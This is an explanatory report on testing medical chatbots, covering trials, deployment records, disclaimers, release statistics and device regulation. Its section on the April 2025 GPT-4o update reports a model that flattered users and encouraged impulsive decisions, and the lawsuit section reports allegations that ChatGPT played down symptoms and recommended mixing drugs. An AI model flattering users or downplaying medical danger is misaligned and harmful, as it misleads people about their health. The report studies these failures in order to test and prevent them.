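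The groups that remained differed somewhat in their mix of visits. Specialist appointments made up 35.2 per cent of the structured conversations and 22.7 per cent of the control ones, while primary care visits for new problems made up 12.0 and 22.0 per cent. After adjustment for visit type and other differences, the gains in feeling prepared, knowing what to ask and satisfaction were still reliable, but the gains in wanting to use the tool again and in confidence about making the most of the visit were not.

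Patients' ratings cover only 460 of the 866 conversations. Of these, 79 used the control prompt, so the 57.0 per cent who felt prepared in that group amounts to 45 conversations. The doctors saw only conversations that had reached the end of the plan, so their ratings leave out people who gave up in frustration. About 42 per cent of conversations in each group stopped early.

### Feeling prepared and being prepared

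The trial's main outcome was how patients felt about their preparation. A chatbot that leads someone through ten steps and then says the summary is complete may make them feel ready even if the visit goes no better. Tan and colleagues tried to check this with a survey 14 days later, but only 59 respondents had seen a doctor by then, 13 of them from the control group. About 70 per cent in each group had raised the topics they had prepared, but with so few people, this result is consistent with either a large benefit or none.

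Patients' ratings also had no clear relationship with the doctors'. Tan and colleagues compared the two sets of ratings for the same conversations and found no statistically reliable correlations above 0.3. Nearly all the estimates lay between −0.3 and 0.3.

The two kinds of rating may still be related. The doctors rated most conversations highly, so their ratings varied little, and few conversations had both kinds of rating. A weak relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. Even so, the result is reason enough for developers not to use satisfaction scores in place of medical review.

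### A chatbot before a hospital appointment

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, measured what doctors at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, did after patients had used a chatbot. They randomised 12,498 online bookings made during about a month in the summer of 2025. After half of the bookings, the patient received a link to a medical chatbot and a message encouraging its use. Patients used it before 17 per cent of those visits.

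The chatbot was far more cautious about medicines than about tests. It included a warning in 88 per cent of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation in 95 per cent of its mentions of them. It usually brought up these subjects itself. Patients mentioned general medicines in 11 per cent of their messages, but the chatbot did so in 59 per cent of its replies.

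Doctors' decisions shifted in the same direction. Among patients offered the chatbot, the share of visits that led to a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from a typical rate of 87 per cent. The share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from 23 per cent. Total spending showed no reliable change.

These figures cover everyone who received the link, including the 83 per cent who didn't use it. If the link had no effect on them, the whole change came from the 17 per cent who used it. Dividing 4.6 by 0.171 gives a fall of 27 percentage points in prescriptions for those users, and the same calculation gives a rise of 16 points in testing. These estimates apply only to the kind of patient who accepts such an offer. In Sichuan, these patients were more often young, male and employed.

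The effects were larger with doctors who said they welcomed information from patients, which suggests that patients brought the chatbot's advice into the consultation. Chen and colleagues attribute the advice to safeguards that protect AI companies from legal liability, because a recommended drug can cause harm that a recommended test usually does not. When they gave patients' opening messages to six widely used models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all six recommended tests without reservation far more often than medicines.

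However, the experiment varied access to the chatbot, not how cautious it was. Two-thirds of the patients' messages described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis, and suggesting a test is a natural response. Measuring the effect of the caution would require randomising patients between two prompts, as Tan and colleagues did.

It is unknown whether patients were better off. Doctors in China often overprescribe antibiotics, so fewer prescriptions could be an improvement, but some patients may have missed a medicine they needed or had an unnecessary test. Return visits within two weeks fell by 1.2 percentage points, but this result was only marginally reliable. People may also return less often because they feel better informed, without being healthier.

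A developer would not find this side effect by checking answers one at a time. Advising someone to ask a doctor before taking antibiotics is sensible, and so is suggesting a blood test, but across thousands of patients the two habits together can change how a hospital treats people. The medical developer could check for this before release by counting how often the assistant recommends tests, medicines and appointments, and comparing the results with what clinicians would recommend for the same cases.

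### Tone, disclaimers and warnings

A developer might hope that a cautious tone or a disclaimer will protect users who can't always tell good advice from bad. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 short exchanges with a chatbot. This was a survey rather than a randomised experiment, and everyone saw the same exchanges in the same order.

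Participants noticed most of the bad advice. Depending on the answer, 62 to 87 per cent agreed that the accurate answers were accurate, and 11 to 36 per cent agreed that the five inaccurate ones were. The most convincing inaccurate answer was that a headache and disturbed vision were "probably just eye strain or dehydration". Denecke and Gabarron judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without a clinician's review.

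A tentative tone did little to make the chatbot sound less confident. One tentative answer about a rash scored 5.7 for confidence on a seven-point scale, higher than most of the answers that Denecke and Gabarron had classed as confident. Words such as "probably" may therefore be a poor way for the medical assistant to convey uncertainty to users.

The effect of disclaimers is harder to judge because the answers with and without them gave different advice. Between 50 and 89 per cent of people said they would seek a second opinion after answers with a disclaimer, and between 41 and 88 per cent after answers without one. The 89 per cent figure was for an answer that said heartburn is never dangerous and should be ignored. People may have wanted a second opinion because the advice was so poor, rather than because of the disclaimer below it.

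Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested warnings in a randomised experiment with 500 US adults. A control group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", under five prepared health conversations. The other participants first read a series of cards with examples of bad answers. The cards described either general risks of AI or risks specific to health, and some also explained how language models work.

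The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones. Explaining how the models work had no clear additional effect. The cards also made people less inclined to choose a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

But the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance. In the control group, the people who knew least about AI trusted it most and were most confident in their own judgement. The cards reduced trust most among people who knew least, and raised confidence only among people who already knew more. In their comments, many participants said that users should verify important information, but few said what they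 would check or how.

Lower trust is useful only if people become more sceptical of the wrong answers. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Denecke and Gabarron observed anyone making a real decision about their health. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, people often left out a relevant condition that the chatbot had mentioned, and a general warning could make that worse. The medical developer would probably do better with a warning that tells users what to do, such as call 999 if a listed symptom appears, whatever the assistant has said so far. This warning would also need testing with users.

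### Comparing the designs

The studies differ in whose problem people were dealing with, what the chatbot was compared with and what the researchers measured.

| Study | Health problem | Comparison | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Assigned case | Search engine or other usual source | Choice of service, conditions named |
| Tan and colleagues | Own appointment | Same model with a minimal prompt | Patients' feelings, doctors' ratings |
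| Chen and colleagues | Own appointment | No chatbot offered | Prescriptions and tests |
| Denecke and Gabarron | Prepared exchanges | Other exchanges, not randomised | Trust and intentions |
| Zhou and colleagues | Prepared exchanges | One-line disclaimer | Trust and confidence |

Assigned cases have known answers, so Bean and colleagues could count wrong decisions. They can also include emergencies without putting anyone in danger. People with their own concerns behave more naturally, but nobody knows the right answers in advance, so researchers have to rely on opinions or on what doctors did next.

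Tan and colleagues found a benefit and Bean and colleagues did not, but the two results are compatible, because a structured chatbot can be better than an unstructured one and still be no better than the NHS website. Tan and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so their trial can't show whether patients would have felt just as prepared after writing down their own questions. Bean and colleagues also found that people often failed to supply the necessary details, and Tan and colleagues found that a chatbot instructed to ask for them did so more thoroughly.

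The satisfaction results also appear to conflict, but patients in the two trials were rating different things. In the Google trial, patients rated the chatbot, and satisfaction rose with the structured prompts. In Sichuan, patients rated their visit to the doctor, and 83 per cent of those offered the chatbot were very satisfied, compared with about 86 per cent of the others. Patients can like the chatbot and still be less happy with a nine-minute consultation afterwards. When Chen and colleagues asked users about the chatbot itself, 84 per cent called it very helpful.

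People's stated intentions did not reliably predict what they did. In Sichuan, 84.5 per cent of the patients offered the chatbot said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90 per cent of the others. But hospital records showed no meaningful difference in whether patients bought the prescribed medicines or completed their tests. Only 13 per cent of patients answered the survey, so those who did may also have been unusual. Either way, the stated intentions in the studies of disclaimers and warnings need to be treated with caution.

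Denecke and Gabarron found that trust fell by about two points out of seven when advice was inaccurate, whereas patients' opinions in the Google trial did not clearly follow the doctors' ratings. Both results are plausible, because much of the inaccurate advice in the survey was blatantly bad, while the Google conversations were mostly good and their faults were omissions that a patient might be unable to notice.

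The medical developer could combine these designs by randomising people among three groups: the finished assistant, the same model with a minimal prompt, and their usual sources. Everyone would work through assigned cases, including emergencies that are easy to underestimate, and the main outcome would be the level of care they chose. The developer could then measure what the steering added over the minimal prompt, and judge from the usual-sources group whether people should use the assistant at all. The study would need about 390 people per group to detect a rise from 43 to 53 per cent in correct choices, if each person answered one case.

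A trial of that size could still easily miss a harm that affects one user in 1,000.

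## Records and incidents from systems in use

Once an assistant has many users, its developer can find failures that were too rare to appear in any trial. Records of use can also show whether people follow the assistant's advice and whether its behavior changes between versions. These records are harder to interpret than trials, because often nobody knows how many people had a given problem or what happened to them afterwards.

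### A clinic with a doctor watching

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE with patients who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. AMIE is a general Gemini 2.5 model with no medical fine-tuning. Instructions guide it through five phases, from the patient's main complaint to a list of possible diagnoses. One hundred patients completed a chat with it up to five days before their appointment, while a doctor watched on a shared screen. The doctor had to stop the chat if it might lead to harm, if it upset the patient or if the patient asked.

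The doctors never had to stop any of the 100 chats, but they spoke up in three. In one they checked for a possible emergency, in another they explained when to seek emergency care, and in the third they corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, so the study can't show whether AMIE would recognise one.

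The study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems, but two of the 114 people who started a chat wanted help with one of these. Both had booked their appointments for something else. A developer who limits an assistant to certain subjects should expect users to bring up others.

For the 98 patients who then saw a doctor or nurse practitioner, AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases and ranked it first in 56 per cent. These figures may be too favourable, because the clinicians were sent AMIE's list before the appointments and 52 of the final diagnoses had no test to confirm them. The list may therefore have influenced the diagnoses used to score it. Doctors who compared treatment plans without knowing their source found no reliable difference in safety, but rated AMIE's plans as less practical and less cost-effective.

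Patients also rated AMIE's conversations lower than actors had in earlier simulations, and fewer than half considered it honest and trustworthy. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study.

### A safety net for clinicians in Kenya

AI Consult checks a clinician's work during a visit. GPT-4o, steered by a prompt with Kenyan guidelines and worked examples, reads the notes and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can reject its advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the tool at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Penda randomly gave half its clinicians access. The tool ran silently for the others, so the researchers could see which alerts it would have shown.

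The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, but its two groups add up to 39,579. Independent doctors checked the records of 5,666 visits for errors. The error rates below are calculated from the reported reductions and apply to the main study period, which followed a month of familiarisation.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
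| Ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The doctors saw only the written records. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The doctors often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.29.

At first, clinicians often did not act on the alerts, and 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with an unresolved red alert whether or not the clinician could see it. Some alerts arrived too late because the system was slow. Penda sped it up, had respected colleagues coach the others, and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with access and stayed at about 40 per cent among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4 per cent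 in the first month to 13 per cent in the main period. Penda used the same model throughout, so a test of the model alone would not have measured much of what determined its effect.

Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. In the group with access, the share of visits where the first check of any part of the notes produced a red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent. But the median visit took longer, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

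Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. A young adult with chest pain saw a clinician without access to the tool, who could not see the several red alerts it had generated. An infant with low oxygen saw a clinician who had access, but the alerts did not always appear at that early stage. The reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable. They found no case where the tool's advice had caused harm, but in three cases it had failed to suggest a safer alternative, including one where a pregnant patient received an unsuitable medicine. The reviewers could check the tool's role because Penda had stored the alerts alongside the notes.

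OpenAI funded this study, and some of its staff co-wrote it. Patients reported no reliable difference in how they felt eight days later. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but the result was consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

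The notes were again better with the tool. Experts rated 92 per cent of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed only about 20 per cent of the alerts in the sample and rejected 23 per cent. They had no extra incentives to use the tool this time, which may partly explain its limited effect.

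Michigan Public (2026) reports that one Penda clinician, Njeri, says the tool helped her catch a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A single case like this barely changes a trial's average, however much it matters to the child, and it can't show how often the tool helps in this way. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

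### A questionnaire and a chat with the same medical engine

Symptomate is a public website that recommends a level of care. In *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026) compared its questionnaire with a newer chat version. The authors work for Infermedica, which sells the technology. In both versions, the same statistical engine chooses the questions and the recommendation. The chat version adds a language model that translates the user's own words into the engine's medical terms, so the comparison comes close to testing a change in conversational style while keeping the medical logic the same. The translation is imperfect, though, as about 73 per cent of the terms the model extracted in an early internal check were correct.

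Visitors chose which version to use, and they completed 116,890 sessions between January and August 2025.

| | Questionnaire | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Completed sessions | 100,533 | 16,357 |
| Share of started sessions completed | 73% | 54% |
| Median time | 4 min 25 s | 8 min 21 s |
| Answered a survey about their plans | 5.9% | 31.2% |
| Planned to follow advice to care for themselves | 61.9% | 85.4% |
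| Planned to follow advice to go to an emergency department | 10.5% | 23.7% |
| Planned to follow advice to call an ambulance | 4.9% | 11.5% |

The last three rows cover only people who answered the survey, about 17 per cent of those who started the chat and 4 per cent of those who started the questionnaire. Nearly half the chat users left before they saw a recommendation, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to trust it. Infermedica could have removed the effect of people choosing their own version by assigning versions at random, but the missing answers would still be a problem.

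With either version, most respondents who were told to call an ambulance did not plan to. They may have been ignoring good advice, or the advice may have been too cautious. Some may have been trying out the site with invented symptoms. The records don't show which of these explanations apply, because no clinician reviewed the cases and nobody followed up with the users.

The chat also recorded a stressful event in 13.3 per cent of sessions, compared with 1.0 per cent for the questionnaire. This is probably because the chat included an open question about recent changes in the user's life. The medical developer could add such a question to a prompt in minutes.

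### The decline of disclaimers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. They did not count advice to see a doctor.

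| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

They also report that the share of answers about medical images that included disclaimers fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four models from that year, included disclaimers in 26 to 69 per cent of its answers, depending on the type of image.

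Sharma and colleagues see the decline in disclaimers as a loss of protection. As answers become more fluent and authoritative, users are more likely to mistake them for a clinician's advice, so disclaimers matter more. The researchers want one in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the problem is.

The decline could also mean that models now produce less boilerplate. The study did not count advice such as "see a doctor today", which, unlike a standard disclaimer, responds to the user's own symptoms. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers in only 13.7 per cent of its answers about emergencies and 0.3 per cent of those about medicines, so they were never reliable protection where users most needed it. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, warnings lowered trust but did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot.

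The boilerplate explanation seems more convincing, but the study can't show which explanation is right because it did not measure what users understood or did. It also covers no models released after early 2025. Under either explanation, a developer who relied on the model to add disclaimers could have lost them in a routine upgrade, while a fixed notice in the app would have remained.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

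In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that caused ChatGPT to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

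An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 4 and 9. If the main reward counts for 80 per cent of the total and the ratings for the rest, the honest answer scores 7.2 and the flattering one 6.6. If each counts for half, the flattering answer scores 7.5 and the honest one 6, and training makes flattery more likely.

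Most of OpenAI's checks missed the problem:

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |
| Safety tests | Focused mostly on malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for flattery before release | None |

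OpenAI released the update despite the experts' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to catch the sycophancy, because people often like being flattered. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company's own model specification prohibited sycophancy (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had no release test for this requirement.

The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. Changing the prompt was quicker, but undoing the effect of training required replacing the model.

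OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first and to explain known limitations when announcing updates, even small ones. The warmth experiments described earlier suggest why these measures matter for a medical assistant, since a model trained to please may also agree with a user's wrong diagnosis.

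### Lawsuits over medical advice

In July 2026, Florida pastor Scott Winters sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, nearly killed him, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). According to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, Winters alleges in the complaint that the chatbot first told him to see a doctor but dropped this advice in later conversations. It then allegedly played down his symptoms and encouraged him to ignore friends and family who urged him to get care.

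Winters also alleges that ChatGPT told him to stay in a recliner until he had "8-10 more" episodes. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* reports that he had the embolism on 13 July 2025, hours after one such exchange, and that doctors said his immobility had probably made it worse. He accuses OpenAI of negligence and practising medicine without a licence, and wants the court to award damages and halt ChatGPT Health.

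OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it in place of medical care, Kent reported in *Man sues OpenAI, alleging bad medical advice*. The company also said that newer versions are better at recognising when someone needs medical attention, according to Quartz (2026).

Another suit concerns Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose. His family alleges that on the day he overdosed, ChatGPT "actively recommended" mixing Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a plant-based drug, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). His mother told CBS News that OpenAI had removed programming that would have stopped such conversations. OpenAI said it continues to improve its safeguards with medical professionals, according to Ynet News' *Parents sue OpenAI after teen’s fatal overdose*.

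These reports describe newly filed complaints on which no court has ruled. In a complaint, one side chooses which messages to quote. A court would have to examine the full conversations and decide whether the advice caused the harm. Penda's reviewers were in a better position to judge because they were not arguing a case and had the clinical notes and the alerts.

Developers can base tests on allegations that are still unproven. If ChatGPT did stop recommending a doctor over weeks of conversations, a test of single replies would have missed it. The medical developer could write a case in which a user reports recurring dizziness over 20 conversations while growing more attached to the assistant and less willing to seek help, and check whether the assistant keeps advising the user to see a doctor.

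### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

Incident reports can't establish a failure rate, because they give neither the total number of failures nor the number of occasions when the system could have failed. Suppose the public learns of 20 serious harms from a chatbot in a year. If one in ten harmed users comes forward, the true number is 200. If one in 10,000 does, it is 200,000. Users who die can't report the harm, and many others never learn that the chatbot's advice was wrong.

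The number of occasions is just as uncertain. CBS News reports that hundreds of millions of people a week ask ChatGPT for health advice, but calculating the rate of missed embolisms would require knowing how many of them had one. Users also differ from patients in general. Some turn to a chatbot because they can't afford a doctor or don't want to see one, and might have delayed treatment anyway. And people who went to hospital on a chatbot's advice have no reason to sue, so lawsuits leave out the benefits.

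The medical developer can do better with a sample of the assistant's own conversations, if users have agreed. Emergencies are rare, so a program could first pick out conversations that mention worrying symptoms. If a quarter of these are real emergencies and the assistant misses one in ten, a clinician who reads 1,000 will see about 250 emergencies and find about 25 mistakes. But the program may overlook the same oddly worded emergencies that the assistant does, so the clinician should also read some of the conversations it rejected. To learn what users did next, the developer would have to contact them. Penda routinely phones patients after eight days, but fewer than four in ten responded in the study by Korom and colleagues.

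## Turning test results into a decision to release

A developer must decide whether to release a system before anyone has discovered all its failures. In an assurance case, the developer writes down the reasoning for that decision so that a colleague or regulator can look for weak steps. The case contains a claim about a stated use, the evidence, an argument connecting the two, and the conditions under which the claim no longer holds.

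### Two assurance cases

| | Story writer | Medical assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In English short stories written from the publisher's usual prompts, this version uses listed clichés no more often than published stories of the same genre do. Readers like the results about as much as the old version's. | When adults in the UK describe symptoms in English, this version misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies. People choose the right level of care at least as often with it as with their usual sources. |
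| Argument | A search finds every listed phrase, and readers will notice if the replacements are worse. | Written cases test whether the assistant recognises emergencies. A trial tests whether people describe their symptoms and follow the advice. Monitoring and human help limit the harm from whatever both tests missed. |
| Evidence | Phrase counts in 1,000 of the model's stories and 1,000 published ones, and 200 blind comparisons by readers | 3,000 different emergency cases, a randomised trial with users, regular review of conversations by clinicians, and a tested route to a nurse or an ambulance |
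| Lapses if | The model, prompt, language or genre changes | The model, prompt or reference documents change, the users change (to include children, for example), or monitoring finds too many misses |

The case for releasing the story writer can be short because its failures are easy to see and do little harm. It can also rest on average performance, since a cliché in one story doesn't spoil the others. For example, the developer might accept the new version if readers would choose it over the old one at least 40 per cent of the time. If readers choose the new version in 92 of 200 independent comparisons, that is enough to support this at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

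The medical assistant needs more kinds of evidence because a person with an emergency can fail to get help at several points. Suppose 90 per cent of people with an emergency describe it well enough, the assistant recognises 99.9 per cent of those emergencies, and 80 per cent of the people it sends to hospital go. Then only about 72 per cent of people with an emergency get to hospital, and perfect recognition would raise that by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The developer can learn about the other two steps only by studying people, so the case includes a user trial as well as written emergencies.

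The route to human care shouldn't depend on the assistant detecting its own uncertainty, since chatbots in an earlier test were highly confident every time they underestimated an emergency. A phone number that is always on the screen avoids this problem. Clinicians who review conversations can also become less reliable. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* from the MHRA, the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator, warns that people tend to check a system less carefully once it has been accurate for a while. The developer could mix known mistakes into the conversations under review and count how many the clinicians find.

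The developer should set the pass marks before seeing any results, and name someone who can block the release. OpenAI had no pass mark for flattery when it released a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

### How many cases are enough

If an assistant misses a share p of emergencies, the chance that it handles n independent cases without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for large n gives

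p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

so showing that the assistant misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies takes about 3,000 cases without a miss. A single miss raises the number considerably.

| Misses found | Upper bound on the miss rate | Cases needed to show fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | about 7,800 |

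The developer has to choose a row before testing, because adding cases after each miss until the bound looks good enough would give a poor assistant several chances to pass.

An assistant whose miss rate is below the limit can also fail this test. If its true miss rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has a 22 per cent chance of handling 3,000 cases without a miss. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74 per cent. A developer who expects the assistant's miss rate to be only slightly below the limit therefore needs a larger test that allows for some misses.

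The limit is a judgement about harm. If one conversation in 200 involves an emergency, as assumed earlier, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 means five missed emergencies per million conversations. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what those five people would have done without the assistant.

An assistant could meet the overall limit and still miss every case of a condition responsible for 1 in 2,000 emergencies. Showing that it meets the same limit on each of ten conditions would take 30,000 cases, so the developer will probably have to accept a looser limit for each one.

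### Why repeated answers count for less

Asking a model about the same asthma attack 16 times takes much less work than writing questions about 16 different emergencies, but the answers tend to be right or wrong together.

Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the number by which to divide the number of answers to get the equivalent number of independent ones. With m answers per case and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same case, it is

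1 + (m − 1)ρ

At a correlation of 0, knowing one answer doesn't help predict the next, and at a correlation of 1, the answers always match. With 16 answers per case and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.8 = 13, so 64 answers to four cases carry about as much information as five independent answers.

If all 64 answers were correct, a developer who treated them as independent would put the upper bound on the miss rate at just under 5 per cent. With five independent answers it is about 45 per cent. (The 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for such small numbers, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

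In the ChatGPT Health test, the 64 answers to emergency cases came from only four vignettes. The errors imply a correlation of roughly 0.6 between answers to the same vignette, so the 64 answers would give about as much information as six independent answers, though four vignettes are too few to estimate the correlation well.

To bound the overall miss rate, the developer should therefore spend the budget on more cases. If a clinician takes 20 minutes to write and check each one, 3,000 cases will take 1,000 hours. A program that changes the age and sex in 200 templates would be faster, but results from the same template would again be correlated.

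### Errors by a model judge

Few developers can pay clinicians to grade every answer. Many will use a model as the judge instead, and its mistakes will bias the measured miss rate. Suppose the assistant misses 30 of 3,000 emergencies, a true miss rate of 1 per cent. Suppose also that the judge catches 80 per cent of those misses, which is 24, but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 2,970 good answers, which is about 59. The measured rate is then about 83 in 3,000, or 2.8 per cent, nearly three times the true rate.

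The developer can correct for this if the judge's error rates are known:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that is (0.0278 − 0.02) / (0.8 − 0.02) = 0.01, the right answer. But when misses are rare, the correction is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the developer had estimated that rate at 2.5 per cent instead of 2, the formula would give 0.36 per cent, and the assistant would look almost three times as safe as it is.

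A clinician can remove the false alarms by reading the 83 flagged answers. The six misses are harder to find because they are spread among the 2,917 answers that the judge passed. A clinician who read 300 of those at random would, more likely than not, find none of the six.

These overlooked misses raise the upper bound that the 3/n rule gives. If the judge catches 80 per cent of misses and finds none in 3,000 answers, the upper bound is 3 / (0.8 × 3,000), or 1 in 800, which no longer meets the limit. The developer can measure the detection rate by having clinicians write 300 answers with deliberate mistakes. If the judge catches all of them, it probably catches at least 99 per cent of mistakes like those. But the planted mistakes have to be as subtle as real ones. A judge built on the same model as the assistant may also overlook the same things the assistant does.

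### Retesting after a change

A test result applies to the version that the developer tested. Small changes can matter a great deal. A longer triage prompt, for example, helped one model and hurt another. If a developer uses a model through another company's service, that company may also update the model, and according to the MHRA's Airlock report, the model's behaviour alone can significantly shift how a product behaves.

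Running all 3,000 cases every day would be expensive, but a smaller set can catch large changes. If the miss rate rises to 1 per cent, a test on a fixed set of 300 emergencies has a 95 per cent chance of showing at least one miss. If the rate rises only to 0.1 per cent, the chance is 26 per cent. So the developer could run the small set every night and the full set before each planned release. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through device regulation, recommends getting the model's supplier to agree to keep a fixed version and give notice of changes.

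The developer also has to keep some cases unseen. If the assistant misses a case and the developer rewrites the prompt until the assistant passes, that case no longer gives independent evidence. The developer can still use it to check that the fault doesn't return, but needs new cases to estimate the miss rate.

Regulators are trying to make retesting quicker by agreeing on it in advance. In the United States, a device maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the company expects to make and how it will test them. In the UK, the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* describes a trial of designing updates to a medical tool based on a language model in advance.

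### When an assistant is a medical device

Device law determines whether the medical developer must show this evidence to anyone outside the company before release. This depends mainly on what the developer intends the product to do.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, with some exceptions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains the exception for software that advises health professionals. The software has to meet four criteria:

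1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns such as heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions without replacing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The medical assistant fails the third because its users are patients. The FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

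However, software that meets the definition doesn't always need approval. The FDA publishes a list of lower-risk functions for which it does not currently intend to enforce the rules. The list includes software that uses a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and when to see a professional, and questionnaires that recommend a type of health care facility. It doesn't mention open-ended conversation, although the FDA describes the list as incomplete. A chatbot can say a far wider range of things than a questionnaire, though a developer could argue that it is a questionnaire in another form.

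The UK's MHRA, by contrast, said in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that general-purpose models are unlikely to be medical devices if their developers make no medical claims, while models adapted for or directed toward medical purposes are likely to be. Under its *Symptom checkers* guidance, which also covers AI chatbots, whether a tool is a medical device depends on its output.

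| What the assistant does | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests conditions that match the symptoms | Device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules for simple checklists | May be a device |
| Recommends a treatment | Generally a device | May be a device |
| Only tells people where to seek care | Device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules for simple questionnaires | Unlikely to be a device |

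A symptom checker that counts as a medical device in the UK falls into class I, the lowest-risk class, unless it allows "direct diagnosis", which puts it in class IIa. If its users have no medical training, even a tentative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis. Makers of most class I devices declare compliance themselves, while class IIa devices require an outside review.

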